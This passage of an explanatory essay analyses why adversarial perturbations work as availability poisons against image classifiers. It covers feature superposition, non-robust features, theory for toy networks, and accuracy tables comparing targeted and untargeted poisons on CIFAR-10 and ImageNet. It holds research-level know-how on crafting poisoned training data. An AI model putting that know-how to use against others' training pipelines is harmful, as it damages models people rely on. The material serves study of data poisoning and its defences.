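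An attacker can deliberately make the overlaps add up. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with the "truck" feature by 0.1, and that the attacker can change each feature's input by up to 0.1. Changing the truck input directly moves the truck reading by 0.1. Changing the other hundred, each in the direction that helps, moves it by a further 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains why the network's usual protection fails here. A network can learn negative biases that suppress small false signals below a threshold, but this works only while the total interference stays bounded. Compressed sensing, the mathematics that explains how so many features fit into so few dimensions, guarantees accurate readings with high probability under random conditions, but an attacker chooses the changes deliberately.

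In the 2022 toy networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops this link between superposition and vulnerability into a theory of known attacks, using synthetic toy models and public datasets. The toy results are clean partly because the experimenters chose the features. Networks trained on photographs have no agreed list of features, so researchers can't simply count features per dimension.

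Whether interference is a rival explanation to non-robust features depends on what determines how a network's features overlap. If each network arranges its features by chance, an attack on one network should fail against another, and interference is a source of bugs. *Toy Models of Superposition* raises the possibility that correlations between features in the data largely determine the arrangement. In that case, separately trained networks would have similar overlaps, and attacks would transfer.

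The relabelling experiments are harder to explain by interference. If a perturbation towards "truck" consisted only of small amounts of a hundred features unrelated to trucks, a new network trained on it would learn nothing that helps with clean pictures of trucks, but Ilyas and colleagues' network did learn something that helps. However, the best attack in the toy model raises the target feature itself along with all the features that overlap with it. A single perturbation can therefore contain both a real class feature and interference, so I would not treat the two accounts as mutually exclusive.

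### Features that help only some kinds of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features help a network trained on labelled images, but deny that this makes them real. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in the training data to control the network's predictions. They argue that a feature that captures something about the picture should also help a network that learns in another way.

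Li and colleagues tested this with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains the network to give two altered copies of the same picture similar internal descriptions, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. They trained networks with each method on a robust and a non-robust version of the data, which they made using Ilyas and colleagues' filtering procedure. They then fitted a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method trained on the original images.

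On CIFAR-10, the robust set kept at least 79.1% of the original accuracy under every method. The non-robust set kept 43.3% under contrastive learning and 30.7% under the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the non-robust set kept 64.5% with ordinary labelled training. With a diffusion model, it kept 14.1%, while the robust set kept 86.1%.

Adversarial examples likewise transferred well among three architectures all trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

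The comparison with backdoors is overstated. A planted pattern is absent from clean pictures and so cannot help classify them, whereas the networks in the relabelling experiments did classify clean pictures. The numbers also have a simpler explanation, which is that a network trained without labels has little reason to pick out a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting the label. Still, the result narrows what "feature" can mean here, because non-robust features are useful for predicting labels but may be of little use for anything else. That is enough for poisoning when the victim trains on labels, as Fowl and colleagues' victims did, but the same poison would probably do less harm to a self-supervised network.

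### Why a perturbation contains training images

None of these experiments explains how information about a class gets into a perturbation in the first place. Kumano and colleagues derive it for a case simple enough to solve. There are two classes, +1 and −1, and a network with one trainable hidden layer. Gradient descent trains it with infinitely small steps for an unlimited time. The training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are nearly orthogonal, so the inner product of any two is close to zero. An earlier theorem says that such a network ends up making the same decisions as the sign of

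$$B(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k\,y_k\,\langle x_k,z\rangle,\qquad \lambda_k>0.$$

In words, the network compares a new image z with every training image and adds up their labels, weighted by similarity.

The gradient of B with respect to z is $\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k$, which is a sum of training images. A perturbation of length ε towards the class t is therefore

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,t\,v,\qquad v=\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|}.$$

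An attack towards +1 adds a faint copy of every positive training image and subtracts a faint copy of every negative one. The resulting perturbation contains what the classifier learned about the two classes, though it may not look like any single image.

Now train a new network on the perturbed images $x_n+\varepsilon t_n v$ with the labels $t_n$. If these images are still nearly orthogonal, the same theorem applies, with new weights $\lambda'_n$, and the new network's decision is the sign of

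$$\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n+\varepsilon t_n v,\,z\rangle=\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle+\varepsilon\,\langle v,z\rangle\sum_n\lambda'_n.$$

The last part does not depend on the label $t_n$ because $t_n^2=1$, so every perturbation pushes in the same direction. That direction is towards the original classifier's answer, because $\langle v,z\rangle$ has the same sign as $B(z)$. The other part comes from the visible images with their wrong labels.

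When the targets are random, the visible images mostly cancel out, leaving the perturbations. Kumano and colleagues prove that, as the number of images and pixels grows, the new network agrees with the original one with at least 99.99% probability. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

With a fixed mapping, which for two classes means t = −y, the visible images no longer cancel and all push the classifier towards the wrong answer. If the images are exactly orthogonal, have the same length R and receive equal weights, the formula implies that the perturbations outweigh the images when ε is larger than R/√N. The theorem only allows ε of about that order, so it doesn't establish that they do. Kumano and colleagues discuss flipped labels separately, with the added assumption that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust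 features. The proof is therefore weakest for fixed mappings, the case that matters most here because the poison uses one.

Kumano and colleagues' second paper, on very wide networks, also removes the tight limit on the budget. In such networks, most hidden neurons respond to a given image as they did before training, so they can follow the network's output step by step. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images plus a remainder, and the sum dominates as training gets longer. A training image now gets more weight if it tends to activate the same neurons as the image under attack.

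The theorem compares two explicit sums over the training images, one representing ordinary training and the other representing training on the perturbed images with random labels. If both sums are far enough from zero and have the same sign for a given test image, the two trained networks make the same prediction for that image. Whether the signs match has to be checked on the data.

### From toy data to photographs

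Kumano and colleagues' experiments show that results on artificial data can be a poor guide to results on real images. One version of their theory adds the perturbations to random noise instead of pictures, so the network can learn only from the perturbations. On artificial data with 10,000 dimensions, a network trained on this perturbed noise classified 99% of the standard data correctly. Accuracy was about 30% on MNIST and between 9.7% and 10.2% on CIFAR-10, which is chance. They suggest that noise is too unlike photographs for a network to learn anything from it that carries over.

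With perturbations on real CIFAR-10 images, a fixed mapping gave 42.8% accuracy under an ℓ2 limit and 51.5% under a limit on each pixel value. These results support the feature account, but they come from a deep network that the theorems don't cover.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) supports the same conclusion by proving that ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust feature and that adversarial perturbations then push against it. The proof assumes that the data are structured to contain both robust and non-robust features, which would still have to be shown for photographs. The Gaussian calculation by Ilyas and colleagues has the same limit, since it cannot show how many fragile coordinates CIFAR-10 has.

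### How many perturbations the poison needs

The explanation of poisoning requires only that enough perturbations carry features of another class, and that a new network trained on labels can learn those features. "Enough" is probably a large majority. If a perturbation is only a bug, the picture keeps its correct label and visible content, so a victim can presumably use it much like a clean one. Yu and Sakuma found that even a minority of clean pictures greatly weakens an availability attack.

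By Crawford and colleagues' measure, PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 easily meets that requirement, with only 0.2% of successful attacks scoring below 0.10. At 3/255 the share is 39.6%, so a poison with that budget should be weaker even apart from its smaller perturbations. The random transformations in Fowl and colleagues' crafting routine probably also help, because bugs rarely survive them.

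## What does a network learn from adversarial examples that keep their original labels?

The relabelling experiments gave each perturbed picture the label that matched its faint new features. A poison keeps the original label instead, so an airplane picture pushed towards "cat" is still labelled "airplane". Fowl and colleagues trained new networks on such pictures and concluded that a network learns the faint features but associates them with the wrong label.

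### Accuracy on clean images

In their main experiment, they perturbed all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the untargeted attack, crafted with a ResNet-18, and then trained a new ResNet-18 on the perturbed images. They compared this poison with random noise and four earlier methods, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 throughout. TensorClog alters images so that the victim's training gradients nearly vanish. Gradient alignment alters them so that the gradients push the weights in a harmful direction. DeepConfuse trains an auto-encoder, a network that outputs an image, to produce the perturbations. Error-minimising noise, which Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Unlearnable Examples*, lowers the training loss instead of raising it.

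| Training images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| Untargeted adversarial examples | 6.25% |

Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by only four points, so the size of the perturbations can't explain the damage. Fowl and colleagues cite this result against the common view that adversarial examples make bad training data simply because they lie outside the range of natural images, because noisy images lie outside that range too.

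A network that had learned nothing would be right about 10% of the time, and with 10,000 test images, a score of 6.25% is very unlikely to be due to luck. The victim must have learned something that systematically leads it away from the right answer. Three of the other four architectures scored between 6.11% and 7.16%. VGG19, an older convolutional network, scored 10.98%, about the same as guessing.

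The exact figures deserve some caution because they vary between runs and papers. Fowl and colleagues say that their untargeted results come from one of their better poisoned datasets, because some runs of the same attack produced much weaker poisons. When Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the attack for *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, their ResNet-18 scored 11.21%, against 24.17% for error-minimising noise. An earlier workshop version, *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), gave the gradient alignment baseline as 36.83% instead of 53.67%. Adversarial examples still rank above the earlier methods despite these differences, but the victim does not always fall below chance.

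### How strong the attack has to be

The damage depends heavily on how long the poisoner runs the attack. With a ResNet-18 victim and a budget of 8/255, Fowl and colleagues found:

| Attack | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 76.35% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25% |

Halving the budget to 4/255 at 250 steps left the victim with 40.14%.

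A single step is often enough to fool a trained network, so a good poison must do more than fool the crafting network. Results with different losses also suggest this. The Carlini–Wagner attack raises the score of the runner-up class until the network misclassifies the image, and poisons made with its loss left the victim at 48.40% accuracy. A "feature explosion" attack, which makes the crafting network's internal features as large as possible without favouring any class, left the victim at 83.26%. Plausibly, the victim needs a strong and consistent pattern for some class to learn from the perturbation, and PGD on the ordinary training loss keeps strengthening that pattern long after the crafting network's prediction has changed.

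The random image transformations used during crafting mattered much less. Using a different optimiser, Fowl and colleagues got 6.17% with the transformations and 6.96% without them.

These numbers help explain an apparently contradictory result from Huang and colleagues. They reported that a network trained on adversarial examples, made with 20 steps of PGD against a trained ResNet-18, still learned to classify clean images. They concluded that this kind of noise could not stop learning when each image had its own perturbation. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) attribute the difference to the number of steps, saying that 20 are too few and 250 are enough.

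The number of steps is probably only part of the answer. Even the one-step attack lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-18 by 18 points and that of another victim, GoogLeNet, by 47 points. In Nakkiran's fixed-target experiment, which used ten steps, the network assigned 40.4% of clean images to the shifted class. Shifting the training labels back to the originals would only rename the classes, so the network's accuracy with the original labels would also have been 40.4%. Twenty steps should therefore have done visible harm. Huang and colleagues may also have had one of the weak runs that Fowl and colleagues describe for the untargeted attack.

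Later results contradict Huang and colleagues' explanation for the failure, which was that perturbations have no explicit correlation with the labels when every image has a different one. Perturbations can differ pixel by pixel and still contain features of the same class. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, adding one shared error-maximising perturbation to all images of a class partly worked, and the network's accuracy never rose above about 50% during training.

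### The victim fits the poisoned images

Adversarial poisons let the victim network train, whereas some earlier methods, such as TensorClog, aim to prevent training altogether. Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% when tested on the same 50,000 images without the perturbations.

The results also rule out ordinary overfitting. A network that had only memorised its training images should still recognise them after a change of at most eight brightness levels per pixel value. But the poisoned network's accuracy was as low on the unperturbed training images as on new test images. Fowl and colleagues describe the clean images as adversarial examples for the poisoned network. The small change of removing the perturbation turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

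In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poisons. They then replaced its last layer, which turns internal features into class scores, and trained only the new layer on 5,000 clean, correctly labelled images. The resulting network classified up to 69.99% of clean test images correctly. The same procedure on a network with random weights gave 35.97%. As training on the poison continued, accuracy with the original last layer fell below chance, while accuracy with a new last layer rose.

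So the poisoned network computes features that are useful for clean images, and much of its error comes from the labels it attaches to them. The experiment doesn't identify those features. The poisoned pictures still show real airplanes and cats with correct labels, so the network could have learned some useful features from the visible shapes. Networks trained on error-minimising noise also had those shapes and labels, but reached only 39.56% accuracy with a new last layer, which suggests that the features in adversarial perturbations contribute something. But error-minimising noise may also keep a network from learning the shapes. The recovered features aren't especially good either, since Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% by training a whole network on 5,000 clean images.

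### How the wrong association forms

The process is easiest to follow in the class-targeted attack, because the mapping from original class to target class is known. Fowl and colleagues choose the target by shifting the class three places, so the attack moves airplane pictures towards "cat", cat pictures towards "frog", and horse pictures towards "airplane".

1. The poisoner adds faint cat features to every airplane picture and publishes it with the label "airplane".
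2. During training, two things predict the label "airplane": the visible airplane and the faint cat features. The victim learns to use both.
3. At test time, the victim receives a clean picture of a cat. Its visible shape is evidence for "cat", because the poisoned cat pictures kept that label. But a real cat picture also contains the faint cat features, which the victim has learned as evidence for "airplane".
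4. If the faint features have more weight than the shape, the victim classifies the cat as an airplane.

The same happens to every class. The network labels clean frogs "cat" and clean airplanes "horse". The untargeted attack doesn't map each class to a fixed wrong class, but the mechanism can still work if the attack tends to push pictures of one class towards the same few wrong classes.

An invented score shows why perfect training accuracy and terrible test accuracy can go together. Let $R_c(x)$ measure how much the visible, robust evidence in picture x favours class c, and let $N_c(x)$ do the same for the faint, non-robust evidence. Suppose that the victim gives class c the score

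$$s_c(x)=a\,R_c(x)+b\,N_{g(c)}(x),$$

where a and b are weights that it learns, both starting at zero. The second term uses g(c) because pictures with the label c contain faint features of g(c). In a clean picture, let both kinds of evidence have strength 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The attack on an airplane picture erases the faint airplane evidence and puts in faint cat evidence of strength m.

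The poisoned airplane then scores a + mb for "airplane" and 0 for everything else. Training raises this score, and since the gradient is 1 with respect to a and m with respect to b, the weight b grows m times as fast as a. After training, b = ma. With m = 3, the weights might be a = 2 and b = 6:

| Picture | Score for the true class | Score for the main rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned airplane | 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 | 0 | airplane |
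| Clean cat | 2 | 6, for "airplane" | airplane |
| Clean airplane | 2 | 6, for "horse" | horse |

With a weaker attack, say m = 0.5, b would be half of a. The victim would fit the poisoned images just as well, but a clean cat would score 2 for "cat" and 1 for "airplane". In this toy model, the poison works only if the attack makes the faint evidence in the training pictures stronger than the visible evidence. A real network doesn't have two separate kinds of evidence or a single weight for each, but the toy model reproduces the general pattern in the results, including how they depend on the number of steps.

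### Mixing in clean images

Clean pictures counteract the wrong association, because a clean cat labelled "cat" has a high loss as long as the victim treats faint cat features as evidence for "airplane". Training on such a picture raises a and lowers b in the toy score. A network with a = 6 and b = 2 classifies both the clean and the poisoned pictures correctly, so the victim can fit the whole training set while relying mainly on visible shapes.

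Fowl and colleagues trained victims on mixtures of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images and compared them with networks trained on the clean images alone:

| Share of clean images | Clean images alone | Clean and poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

A victim with 5,000 clean images is back above 80%, so the poison ruins a network only when there is almost no clean data. Fowl and colleagues use a more modest test, whether the poisoned images are worth adding at all, and conclude that a scraper would do just as well by throwing them away. That is right when 50% or 80% of the data is clean, where the poisoned images slightly lowered accuracy. It is not quite right at 10%, where they raised accuracy by three points, or on ImageNet, where the gain was similar. But the 45,000 poisoned images added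 only about half as much accuracy as another 5,000 clean ones would have.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect with error-minimising noise. When 20% of the data was clean, their network scored 84.30% after training on the clean images alone and 86.85% after training on the poisoned 80% as well. Liu and colleagues trained on a mix of 10% clean images and 90% class-targeted adversarial poisons and scored 80.40%. In another experiment in the same paper, training on a clean 10% alone gave 68.78%, which suggests that the poisons added more than eleven points. Their networks scored lower than Fowl and colleagues' did when trained on a small clean set alone, so the poisoned images had more room to improve the result.

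Liu and colleagues also give a calculation for why the poison doesn't disrupt learning from the clean part. Let α be the poisoned share of the data, η the learning rate, and $L_c$ and $L_u$ the average losses on the clean and poisoned images. One small step of gradient descent changes the loss on the clean images by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\alpha\,\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_c\big].$$

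If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the poisoned images drop out of the formula. The network then learns from the clean images as it would without the poisoned ones, but at 1 − α times the speed.

To check the assumption, they measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the class-targeted adversarial poisons, it was between 0.94 and 1.00 over the first three epochs (passes through the data) and close to zero after ten. During those first three epochs, a step that helps with the poisoned images also helps with the clean ones. This fits the small gains in the mixtures better than it fits the claim that poisoned images neither help nor hinder. However, the networks were trained on poisoned data alone, so the measurements don't directly test the assumption for a mixture.

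### Whether the mistakes follow the mapping

If the victim has learned cat features under the label "airplane", it should mislabel cats as airplanes, and its other mistakes should reverse the mapping in the same way. Most of the classes paired by the shift of three, such as truck and bird, look little alike, so these mistakes would be quite different from ordinary confusions between similar animals.

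Fowl and colleagues compared two heatmaps for the class-targeted poison. One shows the crafting network's predictions for perturbed pictures of each class, and the other shows the victim's predictions for clean test pictures of each class. The two networks confused the same pairs of classes, though they share no weights. They confused them in opposite directions, as the mechanism requires. For example, the crafting network classifies a perturbed airplane as a cat, and the victim classifies a clean cat as an airplane.

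This is the most specific evidence for the mechanism, because general damage to the victim would not predict which wrong answer it gives. Zhu and colleagues, for example, explain such poisons by a loss of mutual information, which measures how much a network's internal features for a clean picture reveal about its features for the poisoned version. They estimated it at 0.71 for clean training data, 0.67 for random noise and 0.59 for adversarial poisons. Across the methods they compared, larger drops in mutual information tended to go with larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. One exception was a poison built from autoregressive patterns, in which each pixel's noise depends on its neighbours. It had lower mutual information than the adversarial poison but left the victim with a higher accuracy, 17.41%. More importantly, a drop in mutual information does not predict that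 the victim will label a cat as an airplane, so it can correctly describe the damage and still be compatible with the wrong-association account.

Results from a related poison are less clear. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) uses fixed mappings to attack adversarially trained networks, and tests the networks on adversarial examples instead of clean images. Under a mapping that sends each class to the next, networks trained on the poison put class 9 into class 1 in 53% of cases, compared with 12% after clean training. But a different mapping gave 54%, so this error can't depend much on the mapping. Predictions for class 10 did depend on it. Under the next-class mapping they shifted towards class 1, the target for class 10, whereas the account above would predict a shift towards class 9, whose images had been pushed towards class 10. The adversarial test images may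 explain the difference, but the result does not independently confirm Fowl and colleagues' heatmaps.

### Changing only the labels

Another prediction is that the same pictures should become useful training data once their labels match the features in the perturbations. Fowl and colleagues took the untargeted poisons that had given 6.25% accuracy and relabelled each picture with the class that the crafting network predicted for it. A new ResNet-18 trained on these pictures scored 78.98% on clean images. Soft labels, which contain the crafting network's probability for every class, gave 75.69%. The other four architectures scored between 69% and 79% with either kind of label.

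The pixels are identical in the two training sets, so the 73-point difference comes entirely from the labels. A network can evidently learn from the poisoned pictures when they are relabelled. Fowl and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that networks trained on the relabelled pictures do almost as well as networks trained on clean ones, since a gap of more than 15 points remains. Some of the 78.98% may also come from leaked robust features, as Goh warned, because the untargeted attack has no fixed mapping that would rule out this leakage.

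The new labels themselves might explain the recovery, even if the perturbations contain no real features. A trained CIFAR-10 classifier produced these labels, and labels alone can contain information about the classifier they came from. Earlier work showed that a network can learn from another network's outputs on pictures unrelated to the task.

To test this, Fowl and colleagues took pictures of house numbers from SVHN and gave each one the CIFAR-10 class that the crafting network predicted for it. The labels were meaningless to a person, since the network could only classify a digit as something like a "truck" or a "bird". A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures reached 30.19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

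This is far below 78.98%, but it is three times chance, and GoogLeNet reached 40.71%. A network can therefore learn a fair amount about CIFAR-10 from the crafting network's outputs alone, which could explain some of the recovery after relabelling. Subtracting 30 from 79 would not give the share due to real features, because the two effects need not be additive, and a network could learn more about the crafting network's decisions from CIFAR-10 pictures than from house numbers.

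Two other results make it unlikely that the labels explain most of what the network learns. Soft labels contain more information about the crafting network's decisions than hard ones, yet they gave lower accuracy on four of the five architectures. Nakkiran's pictures with non-transferable perturbations are a closer control, because they also come from CIFAR-10 and have labels that the attacked network agrees with. A new network trained on those pictures with random targets stayed close to chance, although it should have learned from them if such labels were enough.

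### Poisons made on a robust network

The account also predicts that a poison will fail if its perturbations contain few non-robust features. Fowl and colleagues replaced the crafting network with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ran the same attack. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images classified 81.79% of clean images correctly, and the other architectures scored between 77.70% and 85.58%.

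The choice of an ordinary crafting network mattered far less. Five were tested against all five victims, including a VGG19 and a plain convolutional network, and accuracy always stayed between 6.11% and 23.77%. Crafting poisons on the victim's own architecture brought no clear advantage, since poisons made on a ResNet-18 harmed a VGG19 more than poisons made on a VGG19 did. This fits the earlier evidence that ordinary networks share many of their fragile features.

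Another, simpler explanation is that a robust network is hard to fool within the budget, so attacking it produces perturbations that contain little evidence for any other class, robust or not. If so, the experiment shows that the perturbations need to contain strong evidence for another class, but not that this evidence has to be non-robust. The poison also did some harm, lowering the ResNet-18's accuracy by about 13 points.

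### Recognising cats without any pictures of cats

In one experiment, Fowl and colleagues started from class-targeted poisons and relabelled each picture with its target class. Airplane pictures with faint cat features were now labelled "cat", and cat pictures with faint frog features were labelled "frog". They then deleted every picture that actually showed a cat and trained a new network on the rest.

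The network could still classify clean pictures of cats as "cat", although every training example with that label was a photograph of an airplane. An airplane's shape doesn't help a network recognise a cat, so the network must have learned about cats from the perturbations.

The experiment is less decisive about which kind of cat feature the network learned. The real cats were labeled "frog", so deleting them also removed the penalty for using robust cat features to predict "cat". If the attack shifted some robust features of the airplane pictures slightly towards "cat", the new network could have learned from them.

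The network failed to recognise clean frogs, however, and tended to classify them as trucks. Part of the reason is that only cat pictures had been pushed towards "frog", so deleting them left no training example with that label. The attack had pushed the real frog pictures towards "truck", and they carried that label. The network had therefore also learned to associate a frog's visible shape with "truck", and it relied on that shape when the faint frog features had no competing label of their own.

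## Why can a targeted attack do more damage than an untargeted one?

An untargeted attack is better at fooling a trained network because it can push each picture towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. A class-targeted attack has to push every frog towards "truck", for example, even the frogs that are closer to "cat". For poisoning, however, the untargeted attack is at best about as good as the class-targeted one, and it is far worse on datasets with many classes.

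### Accuracy under the two attacks

Fowl and colleagues ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their ResNet-18 victims reached the following accuracies on clean test images:

| Dataset and budget | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 40.14% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6.25% | 7.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 36.63% | 1.45% |

The untargeted ImageNet poison leaves the victim model with more than half of the 66.56% accuracy it would reach on clean data. The class-targeted poison reduces that accuracy to almost zero, even at half the budget.

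In another ImageNet experiment, Fowl and colleagues trained victim models for 40 epochs instead of 100. The older gradient alignment method left them with 37.58% accuracy, and the class-targeted attack left them with 1.57%. Allowing for the different training lengths, untargeted adversarial examples do about as well on ImageNet as gradient alignment, which they beat easily on CIFAR-10, so most of the class-targeted attack's advantage over gradient alignment on ImageNet comes from the fixed target.

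On CIFAR-10, the gain from targeting depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, targeting lowered the accuracy of all five victim architectures by 13 to 24 points. At 8/255, switching from the untargeted to the class-targeted attack lowered VGG19's accuracy from 10.98% to 7.03%, raised MobileNetV2's slightly from 6.11% to 7.15%, and made no real difference to GoogLeNet's. Both poisons pushed most victims below chance at this larger budget, so there was little accuracy left to remove.

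The ImageNet victims' accuracy of 1.45% is useless in practice but still above chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes.

ImageNet has more classes than CIFAR-10, but it also has larger pictures and more of them, so these results don't show which difference matters. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, give a better comparison by running both attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has the same number and size of pictures but 100 classes instead of 10. On CIFAR-10, the victims scored 9.5% with the class-targeted poison and 9.6% with the untargeted one. On CIFAR-100, they scored 3.2% with the class-targeted poison and 42.7% with the untargeted one.

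Clean training on CIFAR-100 gave 77.4% accuracy, so the untargeted poison left the victim model with 55% of its normal accuracy, the same share as on ImageNet. The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks can therefore occur with small images too. The most likely cause is the number of classes, although CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, which may contribute.

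### The concentration hypothesis

Fowl and colleagues also suspect that untargeted attacks can do less damage because they add features from too few classes. They use a table called the attack matrix, which records the classes that the crafting network predicts for the attacked pictures of each true class. They found that under untargeted attacks, these predictions can fall in relatively few classes. The faint features of those classes then appear under many different labels. Because such features don't help tell the labels apart, the victim network may not learn to use them. A class-targeted attack avoids this by adding features of a separate class to the pictures under each label.

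In their appendix, Fowl and colleagues use the same idea to explain why some untargeted poisons are much weaker than others. They think the attack's starting point strongly affects which class each picture moves towards, and so which features the victim can confuse. They show a heatmap of one untargeted attack that "well distributes" its targets, meaning it does not push every class towards the same one, and suggest that this matters for success.

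"Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons" presents all of this as hypothesis. The paper includes no attack matrix for ImageNet, where the hypothesis matters most, and one heatmap can't establish that well-spread poisons do more damage than concentrated ones. The instability is better established, since it appeared in the paper's own runs. A data owner could work around it by crafting several poisons and testing each on a trial victim. A fixed mapping removes the need for this selection, but it introduces a regularity that a victim might exploit.

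For ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues propose that an untargeted attack does less damage because its images fall into too few target classes. This is nearly the opposite of another explanation people often give, that an untargeted attack scatters its images across many wrong labels and so gives the victim no consistent signal. Either pattern would make the injected features poor predictors of the label, but the two would look different in an attack matrix.

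### How an untargeted attack settles on a class

The training loss gives a reason why the starting point can matter so much. Let $z_j$ be the crafting network's score for class j, and $p_j$ the probability it assigns to that class. For a picture whose true class is y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\left(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\right).$$

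Each step of the untargeted attack follows the signs of this gradient. It pushes the picture away from its true class and towards the other classes, each weighted by its current probability. An early lead tends to grow, because a step that raises the score of "cat" also raises its probability, which gives "cat" more weight in the next step. A small difference at the start can therefore determine which class the picture ends up in.

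If the crafting network tends to assign higher probability to certain classes when its predictions are uncertain, those will often be the most probable wrong classes early in the attack, and the attack matrix will be concentrated. The untargeted objective doesn't discourage this concentration, because the loss on one picture doesn't depend on which classes the network assigns to the others. We can't tell from the formula whether real networks have this tendency on ImageNet.

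With only two classes, this problem disappears, because raising the loss on one label means lowering it on the other, so untargeted and class-targeted attacks take identical steps. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses a two-class case that shows how much harm such an attack can do. Each example has one robust feature with mean 1 or −1, depending on the class, and d faint features with mean η or −η. Each feature has independent Gaussian noise, here with standard deviation 1. An attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse the sign of every faint feature's mean while leaving the robust feature alone.

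The best classifier for the poisoned data then gives the robust feature a weight of 1 and each faint feature a weight of −η. On clean data, its accuracy works out as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. With η = 0.01 and 30,000 faint features, dη² is 3 and the accuracy is 15.9%, far below the 50% from guessing. The best classifier for the clean data would score 97.7%. The faint features do this damage because they all point to the same wrong label, and with two classes there is no other wrong label for them to point to.

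### How well the injected class predicts the label

With ten classes, the same amount of perturbation can give the victim very different amounts of information. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical poison that has equally many pictures of each CIFAR-10 class. Each row is a label, and each column is the class whose faint features the attack adds. T marks the target class for each label in a class-targeted attack with a shift of three. C marks the target class in an extremely concentrated attack, which pushes frogs towards "cat" and the other nine classes towards "frog".

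| Label | airplane | auto | bird | cat | deer | dog | frog | horse | ship | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | | | | T | | | C | | | |
| automobile | | | | | T | | C | | | |
| bird | | | | | | T | C | | | |
| cat | | | | | | | T, C | | | |
| deer | | | | | | | C | T | | |
| dog | | | | | | | C | | T | |
| frog | | | | C | | | | | | T |
| horse | T | | | | | | C | | | |
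| ship | | T | | | | | C | | | |
| truck | | | T | | | | C | | | |

An evenly scattered attack would put a ninth of each row's pictures in every cell except the one on the diagonal.

The victim network can pick up the injected features, which give the column, and has to predict the label, which is the row. Without any features, the ten labels are equally likely, and the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The information in the injected class is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty on average:

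$$I=\log_2 10-\sum_j P(j)\,H(\text{label}\mid j).$$

Here P(j) is the share of pictures with injected class j, and H is the uncertainty that remains about the label once j is known.

| Attack pattern | Labels still possible | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted | One | 3.32 bits |
| Each class split evenly between the next two | Two | 2.32 bits |
| Nine classes to "frog", frogs to "cat" | Nine for "frog", one for "cat" | 0.47 bits |
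| Even scatter | Nine | 0.15 bits |

This is an illustration, not a calculation by Fowl and colleagues, and a real attack matrix is unlikely to be this regular. It shows that either concentration or scatter can make the injected features nearly useless for predicting the label. It also suggests how an untargeted attack can match a class-targeted one on CIFAR-10. If the attack tends to move each class's pictures towards one or two wrong classes, and these differ from class to class, the features keep most of their predictive value even if no one chooses a mapping between classes in advance.

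An untargeted attack can lose more information about the label when there are more classes. With 1,000 classes, a permutation gives 9.97 bits of information about the label. If an untargeted attack pushed all the pictures into only 20 classes, the injected class could give at most 4.32 bits, and an average of at least 50 labels would share each set of features. If the attack scattered the pictures evenly over the other 999 classes, the injected class would give about 0.001 bits.

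### Why a scattered attack can still push accuracy below chance

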